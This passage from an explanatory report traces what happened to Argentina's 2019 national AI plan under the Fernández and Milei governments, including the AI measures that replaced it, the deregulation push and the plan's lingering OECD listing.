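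She herself gives more weight to money. She found that none of the Latin American plans specified a budget for AI, and that they included finding the funds among their objectives. She also thought the Argentine plan proposed too many new institutions for a country with 58% annual inflation, poor coordination between ministries and a high turnover of officials. These are good reasons to think the plan would have been hard to carry out, but weaker evidence about why Fernández's officials did not try.

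Peirano told her that a national plan mattered less for promoting AI than for setting up an investment committee, which would make clear where to put resources. He was a senior official in a government that already had a national plan on file, but he evidently did not think it served that purpose.

Other likely causes are inferred from the timing. Within days of taking office, Fernández reorganized the ministries. He made science a ministry again, separate from education, split production and labour into two ministries, and replaced Modernization with a new Secretariat of Public Innovation. These changes affected all four bodies responsible for the plan's chapters, so someone would have had to reassign every chapter before work could start.

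The pandemic could explain the plan's lack of progress in 2020. The first questions in Report 125 are about emergency credit for small companies, testing laboratories and hospital beds, and a long-term AI plan with no staff was easy to postpone. But the pandemic does not explain why the same government started a new AI programme in 2021 without returning to the plan. Party rivalry may be the reason, since the plan had Macri's name on its authorities page, but there is no direct evidence for it.

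Ortiz Recalde recommended that Argentina revive and adapt the 2019 plan. She wanted the government to establish the ethics committee, choose a few industries to prioritize, decide how to allocate money, and use existing Google and Microsoft programmes instead of creating so many public bodies. She also suggested that the political parties agree to continue the work whoever was in power. No government is known to have followed this advice.

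### What the Fernández government did instead

Fernández's officials did take an interest in AI. Gustavo Béliz, his secretary of strategic affairs, had published an article on AI in Latin America in 2018, and in November 2021 he created an Artificial Intelligence Program by Resolution 90/2021. Other offices followed with their own projects. The table lists the main ones, with the stated basis or purpose of each and the nearest idea in the plan.

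| Measure | Responsible office | Stated basis or purpose | Nearest idea in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Program, November 2021 | Secretariat of Strategic Affairs | Support for the Economic and Social Council | Promotion of AI in general |
| CAMIA, a proposed AI centre, April 2022 | Economic and Social Council | The council's work on AI | AI Innovation Laboratory |
| Planned $35 million loan, 2023 | Agencia I+D+i and the knowledge economy secretariat | More exports from the knowledge economy | Research grants and the laboratory |
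| Recommendations on trustworthy AI, June 2023 | Undersecretariat of Information Technologies | UNESCO, OECD, G20 and Asilomar documents | Safeguards for public-sector AI |
| Interministerial board, September 2023 | Cabinet chief's office | Law of Ministries and two decrees | Executive Board |

The plan is not among the stated bases of any of these measures. It may be mentioned in passing in an annex, but none of the measures seems to have taken its mandate from the plan.

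Béliz's programme was meant to support the Economic and Social Council, where the government consulted business, unions and others. It led to CAMIA, the Argentine Multidisciplinary Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which the government presented on 5 April 2022. At a forum that June, officials discussed a design in which the centre would bring public and private organizations together, identify needs for training and research, transfer technology to industry and secure its own long-term funding. This design resembled the AI Innovation Laboratory in the 2019 plan, but the new government was designing its centre from scratch. According to Vercelli, CAMIA had published no documents by the end of 2023.

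The centre depended on a loan from the Inter-American Development Bank that apparently went to the science ministry instead. In 2023 Peirano's agency was working with the bank on a $35 million programme. El Cronista's *Avanza un crédito del BID* describes it as a joint project with the knowledge economy secretariat to increase exports. Part of the money would pay for an AI centre, possibly CAMIA under another name, which would also draw up an agenda for regulation. The rest would go to research networks, university chairs and companies developing AI products they could sell abroad.

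Unlike the 2019 plan, this programme had a definite sum of money attached. Its contents overlap with the plan's research chapter, but Vercelli matched it to the science ministry's own newer plan, the National Plan for Science, Technology and Innovation 2030, from 2022.

The June 2023 recommendations are the closest to the 2019 plan in content. They advised public bodies to form diverse teams, train their staff, consider whether a problem needed AI at all, and imagine in advance how a project might fail. They went further than the plan on human control, since the plan called for a person to take part in automated decisions only "whenever relevant". El Cronista's *El Gobierno presentó un manual de buenas prácticas de inteligencia artificial*, apparently about the same document, quotes a rule that responsibility and oversight must always rest with humans. The government hoped to extend the guidance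 to provinces and municipalities, and to companies on a non-binding basis.

The similarity between the plan and the 2023 recommendations is probably due to common sources. Both used the OECD principles, though the 2023 recommendations also used UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which did not exist until 2021. The data-protection agency's programme on transparency and personal data in AI, started in 2023, may not have resulted from the plan either. The plan had called for an agreement with the agency on ethical AI, but the agency had its own reasons to take up the subject.

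The clearest sign that the government did not regard the plan as its policy is that, nearly four years after Macri's government approved it, the cabinet chief's office gave a new interministerial board the job of designing a comprehensive AI strategy. The Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros' *Decisión Administrativa 750/2023* (2023), which created the board, opens by listing its legal grounds, which include the Law of Ministries, the 2019 decree that reorganized the administration, and the 2021 decree that established the Economic and Social Council, but not the plan or the Digital Agenda decree.

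The new measures were not well connected to one another either. Vercelli wrote that the initiatives in his survey "seem to be pieces of different puzzles". A single plan might have given these offices common goals, although the 2019 plan would have needed much more work first.

### Milei's AI hub

Milei's government kept the interministerial board, which still had to design a comprehensive strategy. In Administrative Decision 899/2024, the Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros (2024) added members and made the secretary of innovation, science and technology the board's chair. Science officials were again leading national AI policy, as they had in 2018, but their instructions apparently did not refer to the strategy their predecessors had written.

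The president himself was interested in attracting foreign companies. El Cronista's *El uso de la IA en el Estado* describes his early travels, including the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, where he spoke about AI and energy. He was working on the idea with Demian Reidel, the head of his council of economic advisers. The case for Argentina was based on its natural resources and climate. By contrast, the 2019 plan's drafters had argued that AI did not need heavy investment in infrastructure.

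By 2026 Milei was also offering companies light regulation. In a June *Financial Times* article, he promised the AI industry "the most attractive legal and fiscal framework" in the world, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). In September, Politi's *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas* (2026) described him as marketing the country as a haven without rules while other leaders struggled to control AI.

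The plan's drafters had complained about regulatory barriers too, but their proposals for an observatory, an ethics committee and impact assessments are hard to reconcile with Milei's offer to investors.

Milei's plans for AI inside government have caused arguments at home. Liotti (2026), in *La IA de Milei, entre el juego de poderes*, counted three highly disruptive AI initiatives in two weeks, which had set off legal and ethical debates. Under a draft resolution (Cámara de Diputados, 2026), the lower house would ask the government to explain its announcements on predictive modelling, large-scale data sharing and "digital twins", computer models that simulate public policies before officials adopt them.

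Abroad, Argentina has aligned itself with the United States. In October 2026 it joined the Kyoto Vision, a US-led coalition that aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI (El Retrato de Hoy, *Argentina adhirió al plan de Estados Unidos para impulsar las investigaciones científicas*, 2026). It did not sign the Delhi Declaration, an international text on AI (Ruocco, *La encrucijada digital de la Argentina*, 2026). The 2019 plan had aimed only to lead the region, but later in October the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence that the country had a chance to get ahead of the world (Menghini, *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”*, 2026).

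Civil servants have meanwhile been doing less dramatic work that looks more like the plan's public-sector chapter. The national information technology office is writing guidelines for AI agents in public administration, and there is a guide to using language models with legal safeguards and human oversight. A training programme has reached more than 600 public employees. The government has also added an AI assistant called MIA to TINA, the state chatbot that Fernández's officials launched in 2022. Milei's officials were willing to build on a predecessor's project when there was a working system to inherit, but the 2019 plan had not left them one.

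As of early December 2026, there is no known new national AI strategy and no known repeal or revival of the 2019 plan. A repeal could easily go unreported because it would be a short administrative act on an old document, but a new national strategy would be harder to miss.

Some of the plan's ideas have reappeared in Congress. One bill would create a Federal Observatory on AI to study its risks and ethics, similar to the National AI Observatory that the drafters proposed. Another, the *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* in the Cámara de Diputados, would regulate AI and build up the country's own technology. Its sponsors want to strengthen "technological sovereignty", in contrast to the president's invitation to foreign firms.

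### Why the plan still appears in international records

In December 2026 the OECD's *AI initiatives from Argentina* still listed the plan first, above guides from that year. It described the plan in the future tense, as a strategy that "will establish policies to promote AI development". According to the plan's own entry, nobody has evaluated it.

The list is part of a database of initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organizations. An entry is evidence that a government reported a policy, but not that anyone carried it out. An older OECD entry gives the plan an end date of 2029, so it would look current for years after work had stopped unless somebody marked it as abandoned. Officials in Buenos Aires have had little reason to ask for that, because without the entry Argentina would appear to have no national strategy. The OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation has also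 hosted the full text since 2021, so researchers can easily find and cite it.

The 2024 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index credited Argentina with a developed strategy because of the plan. In an article from the same year, Vercelli wrote that the plan was never implemented. Both can be correct, since Argentina had developed a strategy that no government was carrying out. The index's credit is therefore not a measure of current policy.

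The four measures in the 2024 list from Argentina's congressional library all date from after Macri's presidency. The library's 2025 edition opens its account of the national legal framework with the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, and mistakenly calls Argentina an OECD member (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, 2025).
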